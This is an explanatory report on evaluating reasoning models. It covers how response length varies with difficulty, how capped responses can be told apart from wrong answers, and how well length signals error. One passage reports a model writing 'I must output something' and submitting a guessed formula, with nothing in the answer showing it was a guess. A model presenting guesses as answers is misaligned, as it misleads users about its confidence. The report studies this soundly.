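The cause of this drop in effort is less clear. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly recognises that a puzzle is infeasible, but token counts alone can't show that. Later work gives some reason for doubt. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) reports that, on exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, models spent more tokens on harder questions, but the correlation between difficulty and tokens fell from 0.33 with 5 questions to 0.11 with 20, when the budget was tightest. Difficulty also had little effect on which question they took up first. This suggests that models respond to difficulty while working on a question, rather than judging in advance how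 much effort to spend on it.

### Unsolved mathematical problems

Several 2026 models also write less on mathematical problems that are further beyond them. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 problems, most of which nobody had solved. A program can check a proposed answer, such as an exact formula for a constant or an arrangement of numbers with certain properties.

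Wang and colleagues used their own judgement to sort the problems into four levels. Mathematicians have already solved the ten at level 0. Level 1 problems look solvable with known techniques, level 2 problems need significant new insights, and a solution at level 3 would be a major breakthrough. The models made one attempt per problem, nearly all of them at their highest reasoning effort.

These are the average token counts, in thousands, for failed attempts:

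| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Change from level 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101.7 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 73.9 | −10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.3 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 | −18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.1 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 54.8 | −14% |
| GLM 5.1 | 65.6 | 67.9 | 59.5 | 59.4 | −13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.9 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 64.1 | +19% |

From level 0 to level 3, failed attempts got 27% shorter for Claude Opus 4.6, 36% shorter for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 31% shorter for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Much of that drop comes between levels 0 and 1, but this part is based on little data, because each of these models solved three of the ten level 0 problems and so had only seven failures to average. From level 1 to level 3, their failed attempts got 10% to 18% shorter. GLM 5.1's failed attempts also got shorter over that range, while Kimi K2.6's got longer.

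Token use fell more steeply for OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Pro. Across all attempts, it averaged 34,900 tokens at level 0, 51,200 at level 1, 40,900 at level 2 and 26,900 at level 3. It solved nothing at the top two levels, so those averages come entirely from failures. This rise and fall resembles the pattern on Apple's puzzles, but HorizonMath's levels contain different problems rather than larger versions of the same one, so a different mix of problem types could account for part of the change.

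Shorter attempts didn't mean fewer ideas. Wang and colleagues used keywords to count how often the three open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) switched strategy. GLM 5.1 switched 1.04 times per 1,000 tokens at level 0 and 3.00 times at level 3. Multiplying these rates by its average length over all attempts gives about 58 switches per attempt at level 0 and 178 at level 3. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from about 73 to 99, even though its attempts got shorter.

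Wang and colleagues suggest that models give up on individual lines of reasoning sooner when problems are harder, which is different from giving up on the problem itself. The models also rarely got stuck repeating themselves, since a test found repetitive loops in at most 1% of responses.

Some attempts did end in a guess that the model acknowledged in its trace. On a problem about the volume of a knot, DeepSeek V4 Pro tried several formulas without success, then wrote, "I'm going to fail. But I must output something." It put together one more formula, called it a guess and submitted it. A user who saw only the submitted formula would not know it was a guess. Wang and colleagues chose this trace as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such guesses are.

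### Wrong proofs well below the limit

The HorizonMath averages don't separate responses that ended naturally from capped ones. *OEIS-Equiv* (Lin and Chen, 2026) counted capped responses on 200 tasks that are hard for current models. Each task gives two short programs that produce the same sequence of whole numbers, one found by an automated search and the other written by DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model being tested has to prove that the programs agree for every input, using Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Lin and Chen wrote a valid proof for every task, so all 200 are solvable.

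They tested three large thinking models at their highest effort, with a limit of 131,072 tokens and no chance to run a proof through the checker before submitting it:

| Model | Proved | Capped | Natural stop without a valid proof | Median tokens when not capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 19 | 181 | 74,500 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 71 | 127 | 87,800 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 3 | 20 | 177 | 57,200 |

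Together the models failed 595 times, and in 485 of those failures (82%) the model stopped on its own before reaching the token limit. A higher limit would not have changed those responses. The typical response that ended this way used between 44% and 67% of the available tokens.

These figures don't show how many of the 485 were guesses rather than confident mistakes. A model could also mark a missing step with "sorry", Lean's placeholder, which would be closer to abstaining. The instructions forbid the placeholder and the checker rejects it, so such a response also counts as a failure.

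Automated tools could prove 21 of the tasks with a single line. On these, no response reached the limit, and median lengths were much lower. DeepSeek V4 Pro's median was 36,700 tokens, compared with 78,900 on all 200 tasks. The models therefore wrote more on harder tasks, with no sign of the drop in length seen on Apple's puzzles. Even so, most attempts at these 21 tasks failed, and 13 of the tasks were not proved by any model that Lin and Chen tested.

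The models probably stop on their own partly because they get no feedback. A faulty proof can look finished, as a wrong option on a multiple-choice test does, so nothing in the task prompts the model to continue. With access to the checker, the models might have found their errors and kept working until they reached a valid proof or the limit.

### People and models on the same puzzles

People also stop early on problems they can't solve, perhaps more than thinking models do. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026), a single-author study separate from HorizonMath, compared the two using existing data. The main test was H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles that require working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. The data cover 4,091 human attempts and 1,637 by six thinking models, the smallest of which has 20 billion parameters. Many of the puzzles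 were beyond the models; QwQ-32B, for example, got 380 of the 400 wrong.

Because harder puzzles both take longer and cause more failures, Wang used item fixed effects, which give every puzzle its own baseline in the regression. In simplified form, the equation is:

log(duration) = puzzle baseline + group baseline + β × correct + γ × correct × model

Duration is measured in time for people and in reasoning-trace tokens for models. "Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "model" is 1 for a language model and 0 for a person. For people, β is how much longer successful attempts are than failed ones at the same puzzle. For models, that gap is β + γ, so γ is the gap for models minus the gap for people.

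Wang estimated γ at −0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to −0.50. The equation uses logarithms, so this estimate means the ratio of successful to failed duration was about half as large for models as for people (e^−0.66 ≈ 0.52).

In separate regressions for people and models, successful human attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones at the same puzzle, while successful model traces were about 24% shorter than failed ones.

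Some people who failed gave up early, and others worked for a long time. In the fastest quarter of failed attempts, the median person made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models' failed traces contained more expressions of hesitation, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of similar length.

The data contain only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so the model result compares different models on the same puzzle. Differences between the models may contribute to that result.

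INTUIT, a second task that tests everyday physical and social reasoning, gave a similar but smaller difference of −0.41. Cortes, which tests reasoning about relations between things, was the exception. When Wang analysed the two groups separately, successful attempts were longer for both, by about 52% for people and 36% for models. When Wang analysed them together on only their shared items, the model result changed sign and γ was −0.97.

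The sign changed because the combined regression gives both groups the same baseline for each item, which depends mostly on the much larger human sample. Each model also made only five to eight errors on Cortes, too few to settle which result is right. Cortes is therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that failed model traces are longer.

The H-ARC result is compatible with the fall in token use on Apple's puzzles because Wang compared success with failure on the same puzzle, while Shojaee and colleagues compared larger puzzles with smaller ones. A model can write more when it fails than when it succeeds, and also write less on a puzzle far beyond its ability than on one just beyond it. HorizonMath shows both patterns. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote less at level 3 than at level 1, but far more at level 3 than in its successful attempts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which checked specifically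 for early abandonment, also found that wrong answers were longer than right ones on average across 25 models.

### Large and small models compared

Small thinking models also write more on harder problems, at least up to a point. *THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (Pu, Saxon and colleagues, 2025) measured a question's difficulty as the share of wrong answers over repeated attempts by several models, so 35 wrong answers out of 50 would give a difficulty of 0.7. On mathematics, science and logic questions, a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 used more tokens on average as difficulty rose.

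On average, the model's longest response to a question had 3,881 more tokens than its shortest response to the same question. A single short response is therefore weak evidence that a model of this kind has cut its effort.

Whether a failed response ends naturally doesn't depend on model size in the way the claim predicts. On OEIS-Equiv, 82% of the large models' failures came after a natural stop, compared with 5% (4 of 81) for the 7B model that Oladri and colleagues tested on AIME problems. Both large and small models therefore sometimes stop short with a wrong answer, but the rates can't be compared directly to tell which does so more often. The limit on OEIS-Equiv was 13 times as high, and a model can finish a faulty proof more easily than it can produce a number for a competition problem it has not solved.

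As with small models, the length of a failed response depends much more on whether the model thinks before it answers than on its size. The 72B instruct model averaged only 875 tokens on BeyondBench's hard puzzles, while the large thinking models on OEIS-Equiv typically wrote more than 57,000 tokens before stopping with an invalid proof. The tasks differ, but the gap is so wide that a very short wrong answer is stronger evidence of an instruct model than of a small one.

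## How can a test tell a wrong answer from a lack of tokens?

A test can tell a wrong answer from a lack of tokens by recording whether each response stopped on its own or hit the token limit, then rerunning those that hit the limit with a higher one. A higher limit cannot change a wrong answer if the response stopped on its own, but a response that was cut off might have reached a right answer, reached a wrong one, or kept repeating itself.

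### Right and wrong answers as rival events

Jiang and colleagues borrow a method called competing risks from medical statistics. A patient in a trial may die of heart disease or of cancer, and whichever comes first rules out the other. Some patients are still alive when the trial ends, so researchers know only that they survived at least that long. Statisticians call these patients censored.

CRATER (Competing Risks Analysis of Token Expenditure in Reasoning) applies competing risks analysis to responses, using tokens in place of time. The competing events are finishing with a right answer and finishing with a wrong one. The method treats a response cut off at the token limit as censored, because it would have ended at some later point with an unknown outcome.

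The calculation has four steps:

1. Record each response's length and whether it ended right, wrong or capped.
2. Estimate two hazards, h₁(t) and h₂(t), the rates at which responses still running after t tokens finish right or wrong. Suppose 100 responses are still running at 1,000 tokens, and over the next 100 tokens 3 finish right and 1 finishes wrong. The hazards there are about 3% and 1% per 100 tokens.
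3. Combine the hazards to get the share of responses still running: S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [h₁(u) + h₂(u)] du).
4. Add up the responses that have finished right, F₁(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) h₁(u) du, and those that have finished wrong, F₂(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) h₂(u) du.

At any token count t, the shares of responses that have finished with a right answer (F₁), finished with a wrong answer (F₂) and not yet finished (S) add up to 1. Completed accuracy, F₁/(F₁ + F₂), is the share of finished responses that are right. The chance of a right answer within t tokens is the share finished multiplied by completed accuracy, so a score can be low because few responses have finished or because few of the finished ones are right.

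In the hazard fit, a response that ended with a correct answer after t tokens counts as evidence both that it ran that long and that it then ended correctly. A capped response counts only as evidence that it ran to the limit. Scoring it as wrong would move it from S into F₂, and dropping it would inflate both F₁ and F₂.

If every response has the same token limit, a tester can get F₁ and F₂ by counting. The fitted hazard model is useful for predicting how a language model will do on new questions. CRATER builds each hazard from features of the question's text, a trend over tokens that all language models share, and an adjustment for the particular language model and type of ending.

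### One question, three endings

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the three outcomes with the problem of finding the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. The answer is 97. They print three responses from Qwen3-8B, each with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

The first reached the right answer after 1,478 tokens. It used the fact that any odd prime factor of this number must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 16, so the first candidates are 17 and 97. The second used the same fact but miscalculated the remainder of 6,241 divided by 97 as 13 instead of 33. It rejected 97 as a result and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens, which is not a factor.

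The third response missed the shortcut and tried small primes one at a time. It was still working on 43 when it hit the limit. At that pace it would have reached 97 after roughly 8,000 tokens, though it could easily have made a mistake on the way. More tokens might well have led the third response to the right answer, but could not have corrected the second.

### How well CRATER fits

Jiang and colleagues tested ten models on 2,787 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, collecting ten responses from each model to each problem. They fitted CRATER on about half the problems and tested its predictions on the rest.

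The integrated Brier score measures the fit. It is the squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0), averaged over every token count up to the limit, so 0 is perfect. CRATER scored 0.091 on the new problems, about 9% better than the 0.100 scored by a baseline that ignored both the question and the token count. It scored 0.074 on the problems used for fitting, which suggests some overfitting.

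At the full limit, CRATER's average prediction for right answers was close to the true figure, but it predicted too few wrong answers and too many unfinished responses. A test needs the split between those two to tell a wrong answer from a lack of tokens, so a tester who already has the responses should count the wrong and unfinished ones instead of relying on the predictions.

In all ten models, the rate at which responses still running finished with a right answer rose early and then fell. In the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and in Gemma 4 31B, the rate for wrong answers eventually overtook it. Past that point, a response that is still running is more likely to finish wrong than right in the next stretch of tokens. The data don't cover anything beyond 4,096 tokens.

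### Two models that both score 8%

Here is an invented example with two models and 100 attempts each:

| | Right | Wrong | Capped | Accuracy over all attempts | Completed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 88 | 4 | 8% | 8.3% |
| Model B | 8 | 12 | 80 | 8% | 40% |

The models would tie on a leaderboard, but only model A fits the claim about small models. It finished 96 attempts and got 88 of them wrong. Even if all 4 capped attempts had been right, its accuracy would be 12%.

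Model B's accuracy with unlimited tokens could be anywhere from 8% to 88%. Its 40% accuracy on completed attempts is a poor predictor of how the 80 capped attempts would turn out, because the attempts that finish first tend to be on easier problems. If the 80 capped attempts are stuck in loops, its accuracy with unlimited tokens would still be 8%.

Akimitsu reran capped attempts and excluded any that never finished, which can replace accuracy with completed accuracy. Model B would score about 40% under that rule if each of its attempts had the same odds. But Akimitsu's limit was high enough that only 133 of 45,600 planned responses were still cut off after the reruns, so excluding them can't have changed much.

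The counts from Jiang and colleagues show the same contrast in real models. These are the results for five of the ten on the 1,387 new problems, with thinking switched off:

| Model | Parameters | Right | Wrong | Capped | Completed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 74.2% | 25.1% | 0.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 85.2% | 12.8% | 2.0% | 86.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4B active | 82.0% | 15.3% | 2.7% | 84.3% |
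| Qwen3.5 | 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 97.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 97.6% |

Qwen2.5-7B stopped on its own with a wrong answer in 97% of its failures, while Qwen3.5-9B hit the token limit in 83% of its failures. The two models are close in size and both ran without thinking, so neither size nor thinking mode explains the difference. Newer training probably explains it, although compression may contribute. Jiang and colleagues ran both models with their parameters rounded to 4 bits, and earlier work has linked that kind of compression to longer repetitive loops.

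Qwen3.5-9B matches Gemma 4 31B in completed accuracy, but this doesn't show that the two are equally good, because the 31B model finished almost every problem, including those on which the 9B model was cut off. With unlimited tokens, the 9B model's accuracy on these attempts would be between 88.2% and 97.9%, and only a higher token limit could narrow that range.

### When a higher limit adds almost nothing

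Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, raised the token limit for models they had pruned by setting a share of the parameters to zero so that the models would need fewer computing resources. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model that rarely finished with a wrong answer on AIME problems under a limit of 10,000 tokens.

With half of the pruned layers' parameters set to zero, the model hit a limit of 16,384 tokens in 51 of its 120 attempts at the 2025 AIME (42.5%). When the limit was 65,536 tokens, it hit the limit in 15 attempts (12.5%). But the higher limit produced at most three more right answers in any of the settings that Nguyen and colleagues compared, so nearly all of the 36 additional responses that finished must have been wrong.

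A model that seems to keep generating text without answering may therefore eventually give a wrong answer. With a higher token limit, some of the unpruned 7B model's capped AIME responses might also have ended in wrong answers, which would fit the claim better. But pruning damages a model, so this is only a possibility.

When models had 60% or 70% of their parameters removed, the higher token limit barely reduced the number of capped responses. Many of these models had already found the answer. On the harder MATH problems, 41% of the 7B model's capped traces at 60% pruning stated the right answer as a conclusion. The answer typically first appeared after about 2,100 tokens, and the model then continued for another 14,000. Nguyen and colleagues searched for the answers with text rules, which agreed with a separate language model's judgement on 96% of 250 traces.

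Completed accuracy separates the two by leaving out responses that hit the token cap. Among the MATH problems that the unpruned 7B model could solve, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 77.8% as pruning went from 50% to 60%, but completed accuracy fell only from 95.3% to 93.5%. The share of wrong answers rose from 4.5% to 5.4%, while the capped share rose from 3.8% to 16.8%. Someone who saw only the headline score might conclude that the model had become worse at mathematics, but most of the drop came from responses that reached the cap before finishing.

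To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues gave the pruned models reasoning traces written by the unpruned ones. At the point where the unpruned 7B model had stopped, the 60% pruned version still assigned a probability above 0.9 to the marker that ends reasoning. But when the pruned models generated their own reasoning, they repeated themselves more. The chance that one repetitive paragraph followed another rose from 3% in the unpruned 7B model to 28% at 50% pruning. This suggests that the pruned models could still detect a good stopping point but often didn't reach one.

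### Repetition in capped responses

A tester can look for this kind of loop directly. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026), a study of how to route questions between models, collected 45,000 responses to 500 MATH problems with a limit of 65,536 tokens per response. Only 31 responses reached the limit. In 25 of those, the last 4,096 tokens repeated a block of text exactly, and in four of the 25 the block was a single token.

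Chen did not continue these responses past the limit, so nobody knows whether any would have recovered. Loops sometimes end, as in five long responses from a 70B Llama model that repeated themselves and then stopped normally. Still, a higher limit probably wouldn't help a response that has repeated the same block for thousands of tokens, and counting it as reasoning that ran out of tokens would be misleading.

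One of Chen's models, NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano, is small enough to be relevant to the claim. This 9B thinking model failed 580 of 15,000 attempts. It hit the token limit in only 9 of those failures and stopped on its own in the rest. But its median wrong response was 9,924 tokens long, and a limit of 8,192 would have cut off more than half of the failures. The model would then have seemed to run on without answering, so the limit alone can determine whether a small model appears to fit the claim or contradict it.

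Chen also calculated how many right answers Nano would have lost under lower token limits. It would have lost 4.6% of them at 8,192 tokens, 0.5% at 16,384, and only two answers at 32,768. On these problems, which Nano gets right 96% of the time, allowing more than about 32,000 tokens adds almost no right answers.

High token limits can make runs take much longer. The 70B model finished 14,989 of its responses in 31 minutes, then took almost 40 more minutes to finish the last 11. Llama 3.1 8B, a small instruct model, slowed down even more. It hit the limit in two of eight trial responses, and in the full run it finished 4,354 responses within twelve minutes, then slowed to about one a minute. Chen stopped the run after three hours without scoring or inspecting any of its responses, so the cause of the slowdown is unconfirmed. Loops are plausible, since the same model also averaged thousands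 of tokens on BeyondBench's number sequences.

### When more tokens do help

Sometimes a low score really does come from a lack of tokens. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, ran Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, with thinking on and 64 attempts per problem:

| | Limit 16,384 | Limit 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| Capped responses, both models | 84–90% | 9–18% |
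| Right answers, 4B | 10.5% | 75.4% |
| Right answers, 9B | 16.2% | 84.5% |

With the lower token limit, the models almost never finished with a wrong answer. On average, they hit the limit in about 87% of attempts and were right in about 13%. With the higher limit, they hit it in roughly 13% of attempts on average, were right in 80% and were wrong in 7%. So about nine in ten of the additional responses that finished were right.

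A 4B model that seemed hopeless at competition mathematics got three-quarters of its attempts right with four times as many tokens. The problems were within its ability, so a test with the lower limit would not have shown how it handles problems that are beyond it.

The lower limit also distorted comparisons. On the English problems, the two models averaged 13.4% with thinking on and 55.8% with thinking off and a limit of 16,384 tokens, so thinking appeared to make them far worse. When Taşaltı and colleagues gave the models the same problems in Turkish, again with thinking on, the average was 57.2%. The Turkish score was higher because the models hit the limit in 40% of attempts, compared with 87% in English, not because they are better at mathematics in Turkish.

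The share of responses that hit the token limit could not have predicted which models would benefit from a higher one. Quadrupling the limit eliminated most of the capped responses in the pruned 7B model and both Qwen3.5 models, but only the Qwen3.5 models gained many right answers. To find out whether a model needs more tokens, a tester has to raise the limit and score the new responses.

### Asking for an answer at the limit

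A tester can stop the model partway and make it answer, rather than raise the limit. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) did this in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* with several models, including Qwen3-14B, which is slightly above the usual size for a small model. They cut its reasoning trace at a set number of tokens, closed the trace, and took the answer option the model gave the highest probability. If the model had already finished, they kept its own answer.

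On 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, the model's accuracy was 50.4% with no reasoning. It rose to 60.0% when the model was stopped at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192, almost the same as the 76.8% it reached when it ran to the end. The gain came from the reasoning itself, since replacing the trace with one from another question lowered accuracy by about 18 points.

In a separate experiment with the same questions and a 512-token deadline, Qwen3-14B finished with a right answer in only 18.2% of attempts. Its accuracy was 59.7% when forced answers were also counted. A test that scored unfinished responses as wrong would have reported less than a third of that accuracy.

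Forced answers have a serious drawback for studying guessing, because the tester, not the model, decides when to answer. Many are probably guesses, at least when the deadline is short. Carlon and colleagues also found that when an early answer is wrong, the model often puts most of the probability on a single option, so a forced guess can look confident. They recommend reporting right answers the model finished before the deadline separately from the answers it gives when stopped.

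Short deadlines also favour models that commit to an answer early. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. Carlon and colleagues cut the high-effort traces to the length at which a lower setting had finished, and found that the lower settings were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. At a deadline of 512 tokens, most of the lower settings' advantage came from finishing sooner. Where neither setting had finished, the differences were small and mixed. High effort could reach a better final score if allowed to finish.

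Unfinished responses are also a biased sample. At 8,192 tokens, Qwen3-14B had not finished 18.7% of its attempts at GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Overall accuracy improved steadily with later deadlines, but accuracy among the attempts still running did not, because the remaining questions were increasingly hard. Accuracy among completed attempts has the opposite bias, because easier questions finish first.

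### A test protocol

These steps would let a test of small models separate wrong answers from a lack of tokens:

1. **Check what counts against the limit.** Hidden reasoning and hosts' own maximums can both change how much room a model really has. Akimitsu looked up each host's maximum and excluded those that were too low, which affected twelve models. For one model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, no host allowed more than about 16,000 tokens. A few trial runs on the hardest problems, with visible and hidden tokens logged separately, will reveal most such cases.

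2. **Log the finish reason for every response, along with its length and final answer.** A natural stop doesn't guarantee an answer: in Chen's study, a 49B Nemotron model ended 13 responses on its own without closing its reasoning trace. Report each type of ending as a share of all attempts, and give completed accuracy next to these shares, not in place of them.

3. **Raise the limit until right answers stop increasing.** Doubling it each time is a reasonable approach. Where possible, continue the capped responses from where they stopped, because a fresh attempt may go differently for reasons unrelated to the limit. Check the end of any response that is still capped for repetition, and report loops separately.

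4. **Run each problem many times.** Nemotron Nano solved all but 2 of Chen's 500 problems at least once in 30 attempts. At most 60 of its 580 failures were therefore on problems that it never solved, and the other 520 or more were on problems within its reach. To study what a model does when it cannot solve a problem, select problems on which it almost always fails even with a generous limit.

5. **Allow abstention and score it separately.** The prompt should say that "I don't know" is acceptable, and the scoring should give it more credit than a wrong answer. CRATER has only two types of finish, so a response that declined to answer would count as wrong, but a third hazard for abstention would fit into the same equations.

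6. **Compare models on the same problems.** Each model finishes a different set of problems, so two completed accuracies may describe easier and harder sets. Carlon and colleagues deal with this by pairing attempts at the same question and sorting the pairs by whether both, one or neither had finished. If a small model stops with a wrong answer on problems where a larger one is still working, the pairs will show it.

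## How well does the length of a response reveal that its answer is wrong?

Length is a useful but unreliable sign of error. When thinking models answer mostly factual questions, the wrong answer in a random pair of one right and one wrong answer is longer about 60% to 75% of the time. On a common set of competition mathematics problems, it is longer 84% to 93% of the time. The signal is weakest on hard knowledge questions. It also misses errors from quick guessing, because those wrong answers are short and so look correct by this measure. This limitation matters for the claim that small models guess instead of abstaining.

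### Why a quick guesser looks confident

Suppose a model's three right answers took 500, 800 and 1,200 tokens, and its three wrong answers took 700, 1,500 and 3,000. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives nine pairs. The right answer is shorter in seven of them, so length has an AUROC of 7/9, or about 0.78.

If the model instead guesses quickly on two of the problems it fails, its wrong answers might take 300, 400 and 3,000 tokens. The two guesses are then shorter than every right answer, so anyone who trusted shorter answers more would trust the guesses most. Each right answer is shorter than only one wrong answer, and the AUROC falls to 3/9, or 0.33.

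The average length does not show this change. In the second case, wrong answers still average 1,233 tokens, against 833 for right ones, because one wrong answer is very long. The medians show the change, at 400 tokens for wrong answers and 800 for right ones. A model can therefore write more on average when it is wrong and still guess quickly most of the time.

### Thinking models on factual questions

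Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested four thinking models with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. All six descend from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The researchers used 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, which covered medicine, science, trivia and other subjects. In one dataset, the task is to predict a person's income from census data.

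They compared length with the confidence a model states when asked. One prompt asked for a phrase such as "highly likely", another for a number from 0 to 100, and a third for up to five candidate answers with a confidence for each. They also rescaled the two signals to have the same average and spread, then added them. The rescaling requires a batch of responses but no answer key.

These are the AUROC values, averaged over the ten datasets and three prompts:

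| Model | Parameters | Type | Length | Stated confidence | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 32B | instruct | 0.601 | 0.685 | 0.684 |
| R1-Distill | 32B | thinking | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 32B | thinking | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.756 |
| iw-SFT | 32B | thinking | 0.732 | 0.725 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2 | 32B | thinking | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.772 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | instruct | 0.566 | 0.614 | 0.622 |
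| OpenThinker3 | 7B | thinking | 0.622 | 0.607 | 0.649 |
| Nemotron | 7B | thinking | 0.669 | 0.654 | 0.695 |

In the 32B thinking models, length predicts errors about as well as stated confidence does. The sum of the two predicted errors better than either one alone in 110 of the 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, so they don't carry quite the same information. For instance, among OpenThinker2's answers with the same stated confidence, those with longer traces were less often right.

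The 7B thinking models show the same pattern, but more weakly. Length's average score ranged from 0.596 to 0.695, depending on the model and prompt. Overall, length was slightly better than stated confidence, partly because OpenThinker3's stated confidence was nearly useless (0.564) when the prompt asked for it as a phrase.

Length also takes no extra work to measure, and the prompt doesn't have to ask about confidence. OpenThinker2's average was 0.738 with the prompt that asked for a confidence number and 0.735 with one that asked only for an answer. But length can only rank answers, not give the probability that one is right. To learn how often a 3,000-token answer is right, a tester needs a set of marked answers to similar questions. Stated confidence has problems here too. For example, Skywork-OR1 could choose any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only multiples of five, mostly above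 60.

The main tests had a limit of 4,096 tokens, which is low for thinking models. If the scoring counted capped responses as wrong, those responses were both wrong and as long as possible, so length would have appeared to predict errors that the limit had caused. This probably made little difference at 32B. In a separate run with the same prompt but a limit of 8,192 tokens, length averaged 0.728 instead of 0.735 for OpenThinker2, and 0.693 instead of 0.720 for Skywork-OR1. The comparison is rough because the temperatures also differed, and the 7B thinking models were not checked this way. One of them, OpenThinker3, got stuck in loops at a temperature of zero, so Devic and colleagues ran it at 0.7 instead.

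### Where the extra length comes from

Devic and colleagues attribute much of the signal to forking tokens, typically words like "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait". These tend to appear where the model's next-token distribution has high entropy, meaning that probability is spread over many options. The response could easily have gone another way at these points.

For each dataset, they listed the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy and counted how often these appeared in each trace. In OpenThinker2 and Skywork-OR1, this count rose almost consistently with length (the median rank correlation was well above 0.8) and predicted errors about as well. For OpenThinker2, the count's average score for predicting errors was 0.738, and length's was 0.728. Counting a single word, usually "maybe", scored 0.724, but this result is inflated because they used the correct answers to pick the best word for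 each dataset. In the 32B instruct model, both the 50-token count and length scored below 0.6.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, argues that counts of hedging expressions are only a proxy for response length. For the thinking model Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, these counts predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.807. After a statistical correction for length, the AUROC was 0.474, slightly worse than chance.

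Correcting for length doesn't settle whether the length or the uncertainty comes first. If a response gets longer because the model keeps reaching forking points and trying another path, the uncertainty causes the length, and the correction would remove the real signal too.

Difficulty could also explain the link between length and errors, since harder questions require more working and lead to more mistakes. Devic and colleagues tested this with OpenThinker2 on 10,000 mathematics questions that another language model had rated for difficulty. Length still predicted errors better than chance within each difficulty level. The ratings are rough, though, so differences in difficulty within a level may explain part of the remaining link.

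Training may also contribute to this pattern, but the length bias in GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, isn't needed to produce it. GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so it penalizes each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one. When Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the average AUROC of length rose slightly, from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with a variant that leaves out this division. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.618 to below 0.57 with both methods.

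### On mathematics, instruct models show it too

Devic and colleagues conclude that length becomes informative only after reasoning training. Althoubi found otherwise on mathematics, testing eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. Each model answered every problem eight times, for a total of 74,944 responses of up to 32,768 tokens each. The two Qwen3 models ran with thinking on and with thinking off, which changes the mode but keeps the parameters the same.

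These are the AUROC values for length. The last column is the MATH-500 figure minus the loss that Althoubi reports for the other four benchmarks:

| Model | Parameters | Thinking | MATH-500 | Other four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-Think | 7B | yes | 0.897 | 0.736 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | on | 0.868 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | off | 0.838 | 0.727 |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | no | 0.893 | 0.713 |
| Gemma 3 | 27B | no | 0.929 | 0.709 |
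| Olmo-3-Think | 32B | yes | 0.857 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3 | 32B | on | 0.865 | 0.754 |
| Qwen3 | 32B | off | 0.854 | 0.727 |

On MATH-500, the average was 0.872 with thinking and 0.878 without. The best result came from Gemma 3 27B, which has had no reasoning training. But turning thinking on in the same model helped a little, by 0.030 in Qwen3-8B and 0.011 in Qwen3-32B.

Althoubi attributes the disagreement to answer format. On open-ended mathematics, length varies widely and follows difficulty, and its AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.521 to 0.798, close to what Devic and colleagues found.

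Format can't be the whole explanation, because two of the ten datasets that Devic and colleagues used take free answers. On one of these, TriviaQA, with the prompt that asked for a phrase, length had an AUROC of 0.608 for the 32B instruct model and 0.751 to 0.851 for the thinking models. A more likely explanation is that length is informative when a model writes out its working. Thinking models do that for both mathematics and trivia, while instruct models do it for mathematics but have little reason to do it for trivia.

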